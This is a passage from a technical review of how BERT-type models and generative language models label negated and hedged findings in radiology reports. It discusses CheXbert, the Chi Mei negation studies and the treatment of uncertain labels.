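The BERT model trained only on the rules' output made the same mistake as the rules in all seven examples, which suggests that CheXbert learned to handle this kind of wording from the radiologists' labels. But Smit and colleagues chose these examples because CheXbert was right and the other two were wrong, so the examples don't show how often CheXbert succeeds on similar sentences.

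Across the 687 Boston reports, CheXbert assigned 45 more correct negative labels than the rule-based labeler did, and 9 more than the second radiologist. These are net differences, so they don't show how many negated findings CheXbert misread. Its published F1 scores don't show this either, because they combine negative labels with positive and uncertain ones.

### Why predicting hidden words teaches little about "no"

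BERT has difficulty with negated sentences because it is trained by masked language modelling, and much the same words can follow a denial as an affirmation. Nothing in its design prevents it from reading these sentences correctly.

A small invented example shows how little a model loses by ignoring "no". Suppose that the word after "no evidence of" is "pneumothorax" 50% of the time, "effusion" 30% and "pneumonia" 20%. A model that ignores the "no" predicts 40%, 40% and 20%, the proportions for all mentions together. If p(w) is the true probability of word w and q(w) is the model's, ignoring "no" adds this much to the average loss:

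Σ_w p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)] = 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.2) ≈ 0.025.

Now suppose that during fine-tuning the same model gives the status "negative" a probability of only 0.01 for a pneumothorax that the radiologist has denied. The loss is −log 0.01, or about 4.6, roughly 180 times larger. Fine-tuning therefore pushes the model much harder to distinguish a finding from its denial.

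In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested pretrained BERT on pairs of simple sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". For each sentence, she compared the probabilities BERT gave to the noun's true category ("bird") and to an unrelated one ("tree"). BERT gave the true category the higher probability in every sentence, including the negative ones, where that word makes the sentence false.

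This test is rather artificial, since hardly anyone writes that a robin is not a tree. On a small set of more natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", the smaller BERT favoured the true ending in 87.5% of the negative cases and the larger one in all of them. Ettinger suspects that such statements are more frequent in the training text. If so, a model pretrained on radiology reports might handle stock phrases such as "no evidence of pneumothorax" but still misread an unusual denial.

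Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They inserted negating words into more than 40,000 fill-in-the-blank statements. The larger BERT's first answer was "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". On the two largest groups of facts, its first answer stayed the same after negation for 45% and 54% of the statements on average.

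In one experiment, researchers trained a BERT model from scratch on artificial sentences of the form "x is good" and "x is not bad". After masked language modelling, it completed sentences from its training set with an accuracy of 0.9, but new ones with only 0.2. After fine-tuning to classify sentences as true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. The two scores come from different tasks, and guessing would get about half of the true-or-false answers right, so the jump from 0.2 to 1.0 exaggerates the improvement. Even so, the experiment shows that BERT can learn to use "not" when labelled examples require it.

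### What newer tests add

Later tests suggest that models can learn some sensitivity to negation during pretraining. *Life after BERT* (2022) repeated Ettinger's test on other models. Adding "not" changed RoBERTa-large's prediction in 33% of cases, against 5.5% for one version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. In *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024), whether a particular word can fill the blank depends on whether a verb is negated. RoBERTa-large was again the only model whose predictions shifted in the expected way, and negation had little effect on the predictions of the smaller BERT. All the models still ranked the impossible word first in a significant number of cases.

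In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) tried to improve pretraining by adding a step in which the model reads one sentence and predicts whether the next contains a negation. On CondaQA, a set of 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages that contain negation, the extra step raised the accuracy of BERT-large, the larger of the two original BERT models, from 48.5% to 51.8%.

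*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) expanded the training step from three negating words to more than 200 words, phrases and affixes. On CondaQA, the best version raised BERT-large from 46.8% to 50.1% and RoBERTa-large from 54.1% to 68.0%. Affixes, as in "careless" or "uncomfortable", helped more than common words such as "not", perhaps because the models already handled those words fairly well. None of these experiments used radiology reports.

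Tan and Blanco's other results show how much the choice of fine-tuning examples matters. They used two sets of sentence pairs involving negation, in which the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. BERT-large, fine-tuned on general sentence pairs, scored 6.0% on one set and 62.8% on the other. Models fine-tuned on each set's own training examples exceeded 99% accuracy on several parts of the tests. A model can thus learn the forms of negation in its labelled examples almost perfectly without learning to handle negation in general.

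Fine-tuning isn't always enough, either. BERT-large scored 46.8% on CondaQA even after fine-tuning on the dataset's training questions. The set includes edited versions of each passage, with the negation reworded, moved or removed, and BERT-large answered a question correctly for every version only 2.2% of the time. Answering these questions requires working out what a negated statement implies, which is harder than deciding whether a radiologist has denied an effusion. Still, the results show that a correct answer to one wording is weak evidence that the model will answer correctly for another.

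### BERT against the rules at Chi Mei

In the 2023 study, Weng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and eight related models on 5,000 of the Chi Mei reports, setting aside 500 of these to decide when to stop training. They tested the models on the other 1,000. The training reports came from searches for seven of the alert keywords and the test reports from searches for the other five, so the test reports covered a different mix of diseases. Each model marked every token as inside or outside a denial or irrelevant speculation. ALBERT, which saves memory by sharing weights between its layers, had the highest F1 on this task, at 0.958, and BERT had 0.945.

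Weng and colleagues then compared ALBERT with three negation detectors, NegEx, NegBio and NegBERT, counting only the alert keywords. NegBERT uses one neural network to find the negating word and another to mark the words it negates. The researchers adapted the rules of NegEx and NegBio to the local reports and retrained NegBERT on the same 5,000 reports as ALBERT.

| Program | F1 before local changes | F1 after | Findings wrongly masked | Denials missed |
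|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | – | 0.991 | 5 | 4 |
| NegBERT | 0.393 | 0.981 | 4 | 16 |
| NegEx | 0.889 | 0.921 | about 65 | about 22 |
| NegBio | 0.587 | 0.826 | about 68 | about 109 |

ALBERT made 9 errors on roughly 2,130 keywords, an error rate of 0.4%, compared with 4% for NegEx and 8% for NegBio. The approximate counts are calculated from the published precision, recall and error totals. "Denials missed" includes irrelevant speculation that the program failed to mask.

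Missing a denial wastes a doctor's time by highlighting a disease that the radiologist has ruled out. Wrongly masking a finding is more dangerous because it removes the highlight from a disease that the patient has or may have. About three-quarters of NegEx's errors were of this second kind.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rule-based systems. Of NegEx's 87 errors, 37 involved speculation, which NegEx does not distinguish in the way the Chi Mei labels require. Another 21 arose because NegEx failed to recognise a negating word. In "1.No evidence of tumor", for example, the missing space turns "1.No" into a single unknown word, which a simple clean-up step could probably fix. Without these two groups, NegEx would have made 29 errors, still about three times as many as ALBERT. Sixteen of the 29 were scope errors, such as reading "No improvement of the tumor" as "No tumor". NegBio had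 more trouble with symbols, which caused 49 of its 177 errors, and it often failed to find the keyword.

ALBERT also benefited from reading several sentences together. A Chi Mei radiologist may write that there is no CT evidence of a large infarct (tissue killed by a blocked blood supply) and then suggest an MRI to exclude a very recent one. The second sentence counts as irrelevant speculation only because of the first. NegEx and NegBio analyse each sentence separately, so they can't use the first to interpret the second. ALBERT and the retrained NegBERT made no errors on keywords in such speculation, although these passages are rare.

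ALBERT's lead over the other BERT-type models is less convincing. Weng and colleagues appear to have chosen ALBERT for its score on the 1,000 test reports and then compared it with the negation detectors on the same reports, which slightly favours it. They also trained ALBERT with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) ten times smaller than for BERT and RoBERTa. Any of these models might have done as well with the right settings.

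### What happens on unfamiliar text

NegBERT's score rose from 0.393 to 0.981 after it was retrained on Chi Mei reports, which shows how much a negation model can depend on its training examples. The earlier version was trained on a collection of reviews from Simon Fraser University. Retraining changed both the kind of text and the labelling rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A model trained on reviews is unlikely to have learned that "(−)" after "metastasis" is a denial, and would not have been trained to mask irrelevant speculation.

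Weng and colleagues cite a similar drop in *Domain adaptation in practice*, a 2021 study by Miller, Laparra and Bethard. In that study, RoBERTa detected negation with an F1 of 0.95 on text like its training data, but 0.583 on text from other sources. The drop is smaller than NegBERT's, but it would make a labeller useless for most purposes.

ALBERT scored 0.034 lower on the test reports than on the reports used to develop it. That drop is modest, given that the two sets covered different diseases. But both sets came from one hospital and were labelled by one radiologist, so the result doesn't show how well ALBERT would handle another hospital's abbreviations and symbols.

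### 1,260 models on the same reports

In the follow-up study, published in October 2026, Weng and colleagues examined whether generative language models could replace either BERT or the people who label its training reports. They reshuffled the 6,000 reports into 4,200 for training, 600 for deciding when to stop training and 1,200 for testing. A second doctor independently labelled 1,000 reports and agreed closely with the original radiologist (kappa 0.957).

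They trained three encoder models: ClinicalBERT and large versions of BERT and ALBERT. The labels came either from the doctors or from one of three generative models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. With the doctors' labels, they sampled the training reports either at random or with extra weight on the rarer types of negation, which made five combinations of labels and sampling. They trained each encoder on each combination at 28 training-set sizes, from 42 to 4,200 reports, with three runs each, for a total of 3 × 5 × 28 × 3 = 1,260 trained models.

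The generative models also did the task directly. Each received written instructions and ten worked examples, and had to return the report with denials and irrelevant speculation deleted. A program then aligned the answer with the original report to find which keywords were missing.

With the doctors' labels on all 4,200 reports, the best F1 was 0.985 for BERT, 0.984 for ClinicalBERT and 0.982 for ALBERT. These differences are too small to rank the models, because chance variation in training is just as large. Both sampling methods should include every training report at the full size, yet BERT scored 0.985 with one and 0.981 with the other, and ALBERT scored 0.977 and 0.982.

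Even for BERT, the best model, a score of 0.985 means about 35 errors in the 1,200 test reports. About 11 were false alarms, where it missed a denial or irrelevant speculation. In the other 24, it hid a possible disease by masking a finding that should have stayed visible.

GPT-5.3 Chat scored 0.974 with ten examples, Gemma 4 scored 0.957 and Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.950. Averaged over training sets of 1,260 or more reports, the encoder models trained on doctors' labels scored 0.009 higher than GPT-5.3 Chat (95% interval 0.000 to 0.017), which is barely statistically significant. With 840 or fewer training reports, the encoder models did not differ significantly from any of the three generative models. Recall for the common types of negation, sentential and symbolic, levelled off at about 500 training reports.

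### When a language model supplies the labels

Training BERT on labels from a generative model, a form of distillation, lowered its F1 score by an average of 0.042 across the smaller training sets and 0.022 across the larger ones. Using a better generative model made no significant difference to the models trained on its labels. The table shows results with all 4,200 reports, each averaged over three runs, using random sampling for the encoder models.

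| Model | Source of labels | F1 | Recall: sentential | Recall: symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Doctors | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.968 |
| BERT | GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.949 | 0.990 | 0.661 |
| BERT | Gemma 4 | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.870 |
| BERT | Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.924 | 0.977 | 0.690 |
| ALBERT | Doctors | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.951 |
| ALBERT | GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.972 | 0.989 | 0.937 |
| ClinicalBERT | Doctors | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
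| ClinicalBERT | GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.969 | 0.992 | 0.919 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat itself | Ten examples | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.972 |

With labels from GPT-5.3 Chat, BERT's largest drop was in recall of symbolic negation, such as "metastasis (−)", which fell from 0.968 to 0.661. Of the 169 keywords with this type of negation in the test reports, BERT missed about 57, up from about 5. Its F1 was still high, at 0.949, because it handled the 982 keywords with sentential negation almost as well as before. A hospital whose radiologists often use symbolic negation would need to check recall for that type separately.

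Label errors can't easily explain this drop. GPT-5.3 Chat recognised 97.2% of the symbolic negations in the test reports, and ALBERT learned from the same GPT labels with hardly any loss. BERT may be more sensitive than ALBERT to a few wrong labels, or one of its three training runs may have gone badly and pulled down the average. The published averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

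Weng and colleagues compared an ALBERT model trained on doctors' labels with one trained on GPT-5.3 Chat's. They reviewed the 29 keywords that the first model classified correctly and the second did not. GPT-5.3 Chat had made the same mistake on 13 of these, so the second model may have learned such errors from its labels. GPT-5.3 Chat had classified the other 16 correctly. Of those, 11 were findings that the second model masked by mistake, and four were symbolic negations that it missed. The review left out keywords on which the second model did better, so it can't show the net effect of changing the labels.

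### How far the Chi Mei scores can be trusted

Results varied between training runs, especially with few reports. The median standard deviation of F1 across the three runs was 0.015 for training sets of up to 840 reports and 0.006 for larger sets. The highest was 0.077, for an ALBERT model trained on 252 reports with Qwen's labels, which had an average F1 of 0.897. A team that fine-tunes a single model on a few hundred reports could therefore get a noticeably better or worse negation detector by chance. Even with the larger training sets, the variation is not much smaller than the encoder models' average lead over GPT-5.3 Chat.

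Some patients had reports in both the training and test sets, which could have made the test too easy. Removing these 253 patients from the 1,111 in the test set changed F1 by only 0.006 or less for every fully trained or generative model.

The test's narrow range matters more. All the reports came from one hospital group, and the scores cover only 12 keywords. "Tumor", "metastasis" and "fracture" made up 61% of the keyword mentions in the test set, while "bleeding" appeared six times and "pulmonary TB" twice. A model could misread every denial of tuberculosis without visibly changing its F1. The reshuffling also put all 12 keywords in the training reports, whereas the 2023 study searched for different keywords to build its test set.

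The rarer types of negation remain almost untested. The test set had only nine keywords in irrelevant speculation and none in morphological negation. With only nine, each missed keyword lowers recall for irrelevant speculation by 11 percentage points. Scoring by keyword is also more lenient than scoring the whole negation scope. In "No US evidence of thrombosis at bilateral lower extremities", a model gets full credit for masking "thrombosis" even if it leaves out "at bilateral lower extremities". That is enough for highlighting a word, but a researcher who wants to know where the radiologist ruled out a clot needs the rest of the phrase.

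## How do the models handle hedged statements?

BERT-type labellers are less reliable on hedged findings than on findings that the radiologist clearly affirms or denies. *ChestPheNoT* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the results of three labelling systems by status, and all three, including CheXbert, did worst on "uncertain" findings. But researchers disagree about which sentences should count as uncertain, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model misread the report.

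"Uncertainty" can mean the radiologist's doubt about the image, the wording that conveys this doubt, or the model's low confidence in its own label. A radiologist can be unsure and still write "pneumonia" without a hedge. A model can give the label "uncertain" a probability of 0.97 for "Possible pneumonia at the right lung base", because the hedge is easy to recognise. For a garbled sentence, the same model might return "positive" with a probability of only 0.48, against 0.45 for "negative".

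Searching for the label "uncertain" finds reports in which the radiologist hedged, not reports that were hard for the model to classify. Finding the hard ones requires the model's probabilities, but the released CheXbert program outputs only the labels.

### Which findings radiologists hedge

Hedging is common for some findings and rare for others. The table shows labels from the rule-based CheXpert labeller for 190,460 Stanford reports, as Smit and colleagues published them. The last column is calculated from their counts and leaves out reports that don't mention the finding.

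| Finding | Positive | Negative | Uncertain | Uncertain share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 2.4% | 1.0% | 8.4% | 71% |
| Atelectasis | 15.7% | 0.5% | 15.7% | 49% |
| Consolidation | 6.8% | 10.2% | 12.8% | 43% |
| Pleural effusion | 40.4% | 13.2% | 5.0% | 9% |
| Fracture | 3.9% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Pneumothorax | 9.3% | 25.0% | 1.4% | 4% |

Pneumonia is hard to confirm from an X-ray because other conditions, such as a partly collapsed lung, can look much the same. The figures are rough because the rules miss some hedges. But *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast in Lunguage, a set of 1,473 annotated chest X-ray reports from Boston. The annotations mark 48.7% of pneumonia findings as tentative, but only 1.2% of pneumothorax findings.

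A labeller that handled hedges badly would therefore still do well on fractures but would mislabel most reports that mention pneumonia.

### How likely is "likely"?

Rabaey and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in reports. Explicit uncertainty is doubt the radiologist expresses with a hedge. Implicit uncertainty arises when the radiologist leaves out part of the reasoning, so the reader can't tell whether an unmentioned finding was absent or just not written down.

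Doctors don't agree on how much doubt a hedge expresses. Rabaey and colleagues conclude that asking experts to rate phrases on a scale is unreliable, because radiologists interpret the same phrase very differently. They base this on two earlier studies, *Communication of doubt and certainty in radiological reports* (Hobby and colleagues, 2000) and a study by Shinagare and colleagues (2019) of the phrases that radiologists prefer for expressing certainty.

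They therefore used generative language models to rank the phrases by comparing them in pairs.

1. Google's Gemini extracted the hedge from each of 2,066 tentative findings. Forty-two phrases occurred at least ten times, led by "or" (373 times), "likely" (239) and "may" (215).
2. Four language models compared every pair of phrases ten times, using different example sentences with the finding's name hidden. Each time, they chose the sentence that made the finding sound more certain. This gave 861 × 10 × 4 = 34,440 comparisons.
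3. TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games, converted the wins and losses into a score μ for each phrase. "Most likely" came top with 43.44 and "less likely" came last with 7.07.
4. The language models then compared each of the 2,066 sentences with phrases in the ranking, which gave the sentence its own score. "Probably pneumonia given patient history" can therefore score differently from "probably pneumonia".

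A final formula turned the scores into probabilities:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.089(μ − 24.89))).

Two radiologists supplied the values that determine this curve. Their estimates of the probability of the finding, across ten example sentences for each phrase, averaged 0.84 for "most likely" and 0.17 for "less likely". Lunguage's original annotations labeled both phrases "tentative".

To check the ranking, Rabaey and colleagues asked six doctors which phrase in each of 50 pairs expressed more certainty. The two radiologists each agreed with the ranking on 80% of pairs. Among the doctors who read reports rather than write them, the internist agreed on 86%, the oncologist on 72%, and the two general practitioners on 66% and 82%. Guessing would give about 50% agreement. The two general practitioners' totals differed by eight pairs, and six doctors are too few to show whether readers and writers generally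 interpret hedges differently.

The paper also reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 between the six doctors, which would be substantial agreement, but this figure is doubtful. For the four language models, the paper gives a kappa of 0.860, although any two of them agreed on only about 86.5% of comparisons. With two possible answers, chance agreement is at least 50%, so kappa could be at most (0.865 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.73. The 0.860 looks like raw agreement rather than kappa. If the doctors' figure contains the same mistake, they agreed on 72% of pairs and their kappa was at most 0.44.

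Two doctors could both rank "likely" above "may" but disagree on the probabilities, with one taking "likely" to mean 60% and the other 90%. The formula's values measure how strongly the wording suggests a finding, not how often patients have it. The average value for hedged statements about pneumonia was 0.42, but only follow-up could show whether about 42% of those patients had pneumonia.

### Findings the report leaves out

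A report that mentions only "congestive heart failure" usually implies that the heart is enlarged, but a labeller that labels only explicitly stated findings will leave cardiomegaly blank. Rabaey and colleagues tried to fill such gaps with diagnostic pathways, which list the signs doctors would expect in more than 80% of cases of a given disease. A radiologist and an AI researcher drafted pathways for 14 diagnoses, and a second radiologist and an oncologist reviewed them.

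When a report affirms one of these diagnoses, even tentatively, a program adds the expected signs. Heart failure leads to an enlarged heart and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). Oedema can lead to consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or other material), and consolidation to opacity. The program doesn't do this for denied diagnoses, because "no pneumonia" doesn't imply "no opacity". It added 4,761 findings to the original 14,049, an increase of about a third.

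The added findings are less certain than their assigned probabilities. The program gives each one the probability of the original diagnosis, which Rabaey and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Suppose a report describes heart failure as 80% likely and each link in the pathway holds 80% of the time. Heart failure then accounts for oedema with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and for the opacity three links away with probability 0.41. The program assigns 0.8 to both. Some pathways also add symptoms that no X-ray can show, such as fever for pneumonia.

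The program found conflicts in about 3.2% of the expanded dataset, and in 0.9% an added finding contradicted the original report. These low rates only weakly support the method, because the program mostly adds findings that the report doesn't mention, which usually leaves nothing to contradict. Comparing the added findings with the images would be a stronger test, but Rabaey and colleagues leave that for future work.

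### The same hedge, different labels

Labelling schemes treat hedged statements differently. The Chi Mei scheme described earlier divides findings that "cannot be excluded" into two groups, while CheXpert labels both groups as uncertain.

Two other papers use different labelling schemes. Gu, You and colleagues (2024) published MIMIC-500 in *CheX-GPT*, a set of 500 Boston chest X-ray reports that radiologists labelled as positive or not positive for 13 findings. Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) labelled German reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb in *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*.

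| Scheme | What a hedged finding becomes |
|---|---|
| CheXpert labels | Uncertain |
| Chi Mei | A finding if the hedge may refer to something on the scan; no finding if it describes a limit of the scan |
| MIMIC-500 | Positive, even for "cannot be excluded" |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Uncertain in training reports; present or absent in test labels, after a check of follow-up scans |

Different ways of labelling hedged statements can suit different purposes. An alert system should probably highlight a possible infarct, while a test of an image classifier requires labels that show whether the bone was broken. But a labeller that classifies every sentence correctly under one scheme can still score badly under another.

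The Stanford counts show how large this effect can be. Suppose a labeller reproduces the CheXpert labels perfectly, but the test counts every hedged finding as positive and accepts only the labeller's positive labels. The labeller's recall for pneumonia is then 4,647 / (4,647 + 15,907) = 23%. Its precision is 100%, so its F1 is 0.37. For fracture, its F1 would be 0.97.

The treatment of uncertain labels had a smaller effect on MIMIC-500, but it still determined whether CheXbert outscored the rule-based CheXpert labeller. When Gu and colleagues counted "uncertain" as positive, CheXbert's average F1 on the findings sections was 79.93%, against 77.85% for CheXpert. When they counted only "positive", both scored 76.49%, according to the text of the paper.

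The paper's main results table gives CheXbert 75.94% instead. According to the text, the table counts uncertain labels as positive, but the table's figure for the rule-based method is the one that counts only positive labels. CheXbert's score in that table therefore probably uses the less favourable conversion too.

Yu and colleagues found a much larger drop when the labelling scheme changed. They scored labellers on 685 of the 687 Boston reports from the original CheXbert test, and on 350 Boston reports with labels from the MAPLEZ scheme. They treated two types of MAPLEZ label as uncertain, including one for findings the radiologist describes only as stable. The scores below are unweighted averages of the F1 for present, absent and uncertain, in per cent.

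| Labeller | CheXpert scheme | MAPLEZ scheme |
|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 94.8 | 66.9 |
| CheXpert rules | 78.2 | 43.3 |
| ChestPheNoT, largest version | 89.8 | 67.5 |

ChestPheNoT is a small generative model that Yu and colleagues trained mainly on CheXbert's labels. CheXbert scored 56.9% on 200 reports from another institution, also with MAPLEZ labels, but both the hospital and the labeling scheme had changed.

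CheXbert's training and test reports may overlap, which could have inflated its 94.8% score, but this can't explain why the rules' score dropped by 35 points, since the rules don't learn from reports. Both sets come from the same hospital, so the drop is most likely due to the change in labeling scheme, although the 350 reports may also be harder. The MAPLEZ test also merged some categories, and a larger share of its labels were uncertain (18% compared with 13%).

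ChestPheNoT quotes the sentence behind each label, and another language model, GPT-4.1, judged whether the quotation supported the label. GPT-4.1 accepted 89% of the quotations for present findings and 96% for absent ones, but only 42% for uncertain ones. About two-thirds of the uncertain quotations used words such as "stable" or "unchanged". The reference labels counted such wording as uncertain, but GPT-4.1 was told that it wasn't enough to support an uncertain label. Because of this mismatch, which Yu and colleagues point out, the 42% is a poor measure of how often ChestPheNoT was wrong.

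### CheXbert on uncertain findings

On the original Boston test, CheXbert correctly labelled 46 more findings as uncertain than the rule-based program did. Yu and colleagues count 316 uncertain labels in almost the same set of reports. If the reference labels are the same, CheXbert's recall for uncertain findings was about 15 percentage points higher. This is a large gain, but Smit and colleagues don't report how often either program wrongly labelled a finding uncertain, and a program can catch more hedges by using that label more often.

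CheXbert correctly assigned the "uncertain" label three fewer times than the second radiologist did. "Uncertain" was the only status on which the radiologist did better, but a difference of three is too small to mean much.

Smit and colleagues give examples in which CheXbert was right and the rules were wrong.

| Wording | Category | Rules | CheXbert (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New opacities that are "suspicious for aspiration" | Lung opacity | Uncertain | Positive |
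| "could well reflect regions of consolidation" | Consolidation | Positive | Uncertain |
| "it might be difficult to distinguish atelectasis from pneumonia" | Atelectasis | Positive | Uncertain |
| "mediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged in appearance" | Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Negative | Uncertain |

A hedge, like a negation, has a scope, which is the part of the sentence it applies to. In the first example, the radiologist has seen the opacities and is unsure only of their cause, so "suspicious" applies to aspiration (food or fluid entering the lungs) and not to the opacities.

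In the last example, the radiologist may have no doubt. As with the "unchanged" cardiac silhouette in the previous section, the label "uncertain" means only that the report lacks information. A hospital that collects "uncertain" labels to study diagnostic doubt would need to remove such cases.

Smit and colleagues trained a BERT model only on the rules' output, but it recognised some hedges that the rules had missed. The rules marked consolidation as positive in a report where it "cannot be entirely excluded", and oedema where an opacity "may represent" oedema "versus infection". The model correctly marked both as uncertain.

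But this model also marked some findings as uncertain when the report expressed no doubt. Besides the "and/or" error described earlier, it marked "mild cardiomegaly" as uncertain, although "mild" describes the size of the heart, not the radiologist's confidence. These examples come from an intermediate model, so they don't show how the final CheXbert would label the same sentences. On the Boston test, the intermediate model achieved only about a third of CheXbert's gain of 46 uncertain labels, and later training steps produced the rest.

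### A claimed improvement

In *High-Fidelity Pseudo-label Generation by Large Language Models*, Wong and Tanaka (2025) report a clear improvement on uncertain findings. Their model, DeBERTa-RAD, uses DeBERTa, a version of BERT that handles word positions differently. They trained it on more than 200,000 Boston reports labelled by a large generative model and tested it on MIMIC-500.

| Status | F1: CheXbert | F1: DeBERTa-RAD | Difference |
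|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 0.798 | 0.852 | +0.054 |
| Present | 0.930 | 0.935 | +0.005 |
| Absent | 0.965 | 0.968 | +0.003 |

Gu and colleagues, who made MIMIC-500, describe only two labels, positive and not positive, and counted hedged findings as positive, so one can't calculate an F1 for "uncertain" from these labels. Wong and Tanaka don't explain where their three-way reference labels came from. Their list of findings also includes several that MIMIC-500 doesn't have as separate categories, such as "infiltrate" and "pleural thickening".

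Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. For lung opacity, the paper gives CheXbert a precision of 0.910, a recall of 0.915 and an F1 of 0.908, but an F1 can't be lower than both precision and recall. DeBERTa-RAD's 13 F1 scores average 0.899, although the paper gives their unweighted average as 0.912.

Wong and Tanaka also asked radiologists to judge a sample of difficult cases. The radiologists rated DeBERTa-RAD as correct on 75.1% of uncertain findings and CheXbert on 60.5%. This comparison doesn't depend on the MIMIC-500 labels in the same way, but the paper doesn't make clear how many uncertain findings the radiologists judged. Because the source of the test labels is unclear, the study is not good evidence that DeBERTa-RAD handles hedges better than CheXbert.

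### When 98% accuracy hides missed hedges

Kreutzer and colleagues used GPT-4o, a generative model, to label 25 to 29 possible findings in each report from university hospitals in Aachen and Cologne. The model's instructions included examples of hedges in German and English. It labelled 98.1% to 99.0% of findings correctly, depending on the hospital and body part, but missed many of the hedges. The table shows how many reports with uncertain labels it detected.

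| Body part | Aachen | Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| Collarbone | 2 of 9 | 10 of 16 |
| Elbow | 48 of 78 | 26 of 49 |
| Thumb | 21 of 38 | 40 of 48 |

Together, that is 147 of 238 reports, or 62%. These misses barely affect the overall accuracy because uncertain findings were rare. The 745 elbow reports from Aachen had 29 labels each, or 21,605 in total. If each of the 78 reports with uncertainty had one uncertain label, GPT-4o could have missed all 78 and still been 99.6% accurate.

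The true detection rate could be lower than 62%. A medical student, supervised by a radiologist, checked GPT-4o's labels against the reports, and starting from those labels may have led the student to overlook the same hedges as the model. The study doesn't include a BERT labeller, so it doesn't show which type of model handles these reports better.

### What to do with uncertain labels

A team that trains an image classifier has to decide what an uncertain label should teach it. For a finding that is either present or absent, the usual loss for one image is

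L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the finding and y is the label, 1 for present and 0 for absent. An uncertain label has no obvious value of y, and there are several ways to deal with this.

- **Count it as positive.** Setting y = 1 keeps possible cases in the training data but includes some patients who don't have the disease.
- **Count it as negative.** Setting y = 0 keeps the positive group cleaner but trains the classifier to overlook real cases that the radiologist described cautiously.
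- **Ignore it.** The team leaves out the loss for that finding but can still use the image to train on others. For pneumonia, this would discard 71% of the Stanford reports that mention it, probably including many of the hardest images.
- **Treat it as a separate class.** The classifier learns to predict present, absent or uncertain. Whoever uses it must then decide what to do when it returns "uncertain".

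Another option is to set y to one of the probabilities from Rabaey and colleagues, such as 0.42. The loss is then lowest when p is also 0.42, so the classifier learns to give an intermediate answer. Rabaey and colleagues suggest training classifiers on these values but have not tested whether doing so improves diagnosis.

The choice can make a large difference for pneumonia. If 42% of the 15,907 Stanford reports with hedged pneumonia describe a real case, counting them all as positive would add about 9,200 false cases, or 45% of all positive labels. Counting them all as negative would miss about 6,700 real cases, more than the 4,647 that the radiologists affirmed. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 42% comes from the wording of Boston reports, not from confirmed diagnoses.

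According to Kreutzer and colleagues, whether uncertain labels were counted as positive or negative in the original CheXpert study made no significant difference to the classifier, except for atelectasis. The Stanford reports contain almost exactly as many uncertain labels as positive ones for atelectasis, so counting the uncertain ones as positive can double the number of positive examples. But this can't be the whole explanation, because uncertain labels outnumber positive ones for consolidation, where the choice made no significant difference.

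Kreutzer and colleagues also compared counting uncertain labels as positive with counting them as negative, and found no significant difference for any finding they tested. The average AUC for the elbow was 0.80 with either method. It was 0.80 (positive) and 0.81 (negative) for the collarbone, and 0.76 (positive) and 0.78 (negative) for the thumb.

This experiment could hardly have detected a difference. GPT-4o returned only 765 uncertain labels among roughly 151,000 used for training and validation, so the two versions of the data were 99.5% identical. The hedges it missed presumably received the same "present" or "absent" label in both versions. Kreutzer and colleagues also say the study may have had too little statistical power. Their result gives little guidance for chest X-rays, where radiologists hedge some findings about as often as they affirm them. A team working with those reports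 should compare at least two options for each finding, using cases with a confirmed diagnosis.

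## Do the models work on reports from other hospitals, age groups and languages?

A BERT labeller can keep nearly all of its accuracy at a second hospital if the question is simple and the same doctors define the correct answers at both, but it can lose much more when the definitions change. The largest comparison on children's reports has no radiologists' labels, so it can't show how accurate CheXbert is on them. Another language usually requires training a new model, although a few hundred hand-labelled reports may be enough if rules can label many more.

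### What changes between settings

Hospitals differ in layout and notation. For *Context-Aware Sentence Classification of Radiology Reports Using Synthetic Data* (2026), Kikuchi, Yamagishi and colleagues collected 40 CT reports from each of seven Japanese institutions. The average report had 135 characters at one institution and 339 at another. At a third, some reports contained bracketed markers such as "#1", apparently references to attached images. A model can't be expected to interpret such notation correctly if it wasn't in the training data, which probably explains part of NegBERT's poor score at Chi Mei before retraining.

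The mix of diseases is also different in children. Hegde, Ninan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Modern NLP Systems Reliably Annotate Chest Radiography Exams?*, studied 95,008 chest X-ray reports from a large children's hospital. "Viral or reactive airways disease" was one of the five most common diagnoses, with about 16,400 mentions. The 14 CheXpert categories don't include it, so CheXbert can't record it.

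Doctors also set different thresholds for calling something abnormal. The neuroradiologists who labelled brain MRI reports for Wood and colleagues treated perivascular spaces, the fluid-filled gaps around small blood vessels, as normal unless they were very large. The model marked one report as abnormal because it described a "well defined lesion", which the team thought was probably a perivascular space. The same answer would be correct at a hospital that records every perivascular space. What radiologists mention also depends on the referring doctor's question. A radiologist looking for signs of dementia may mention slight brain shrinkage that a colleague reporting on an aneurysm leaves out.

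### New wording or new definitions?

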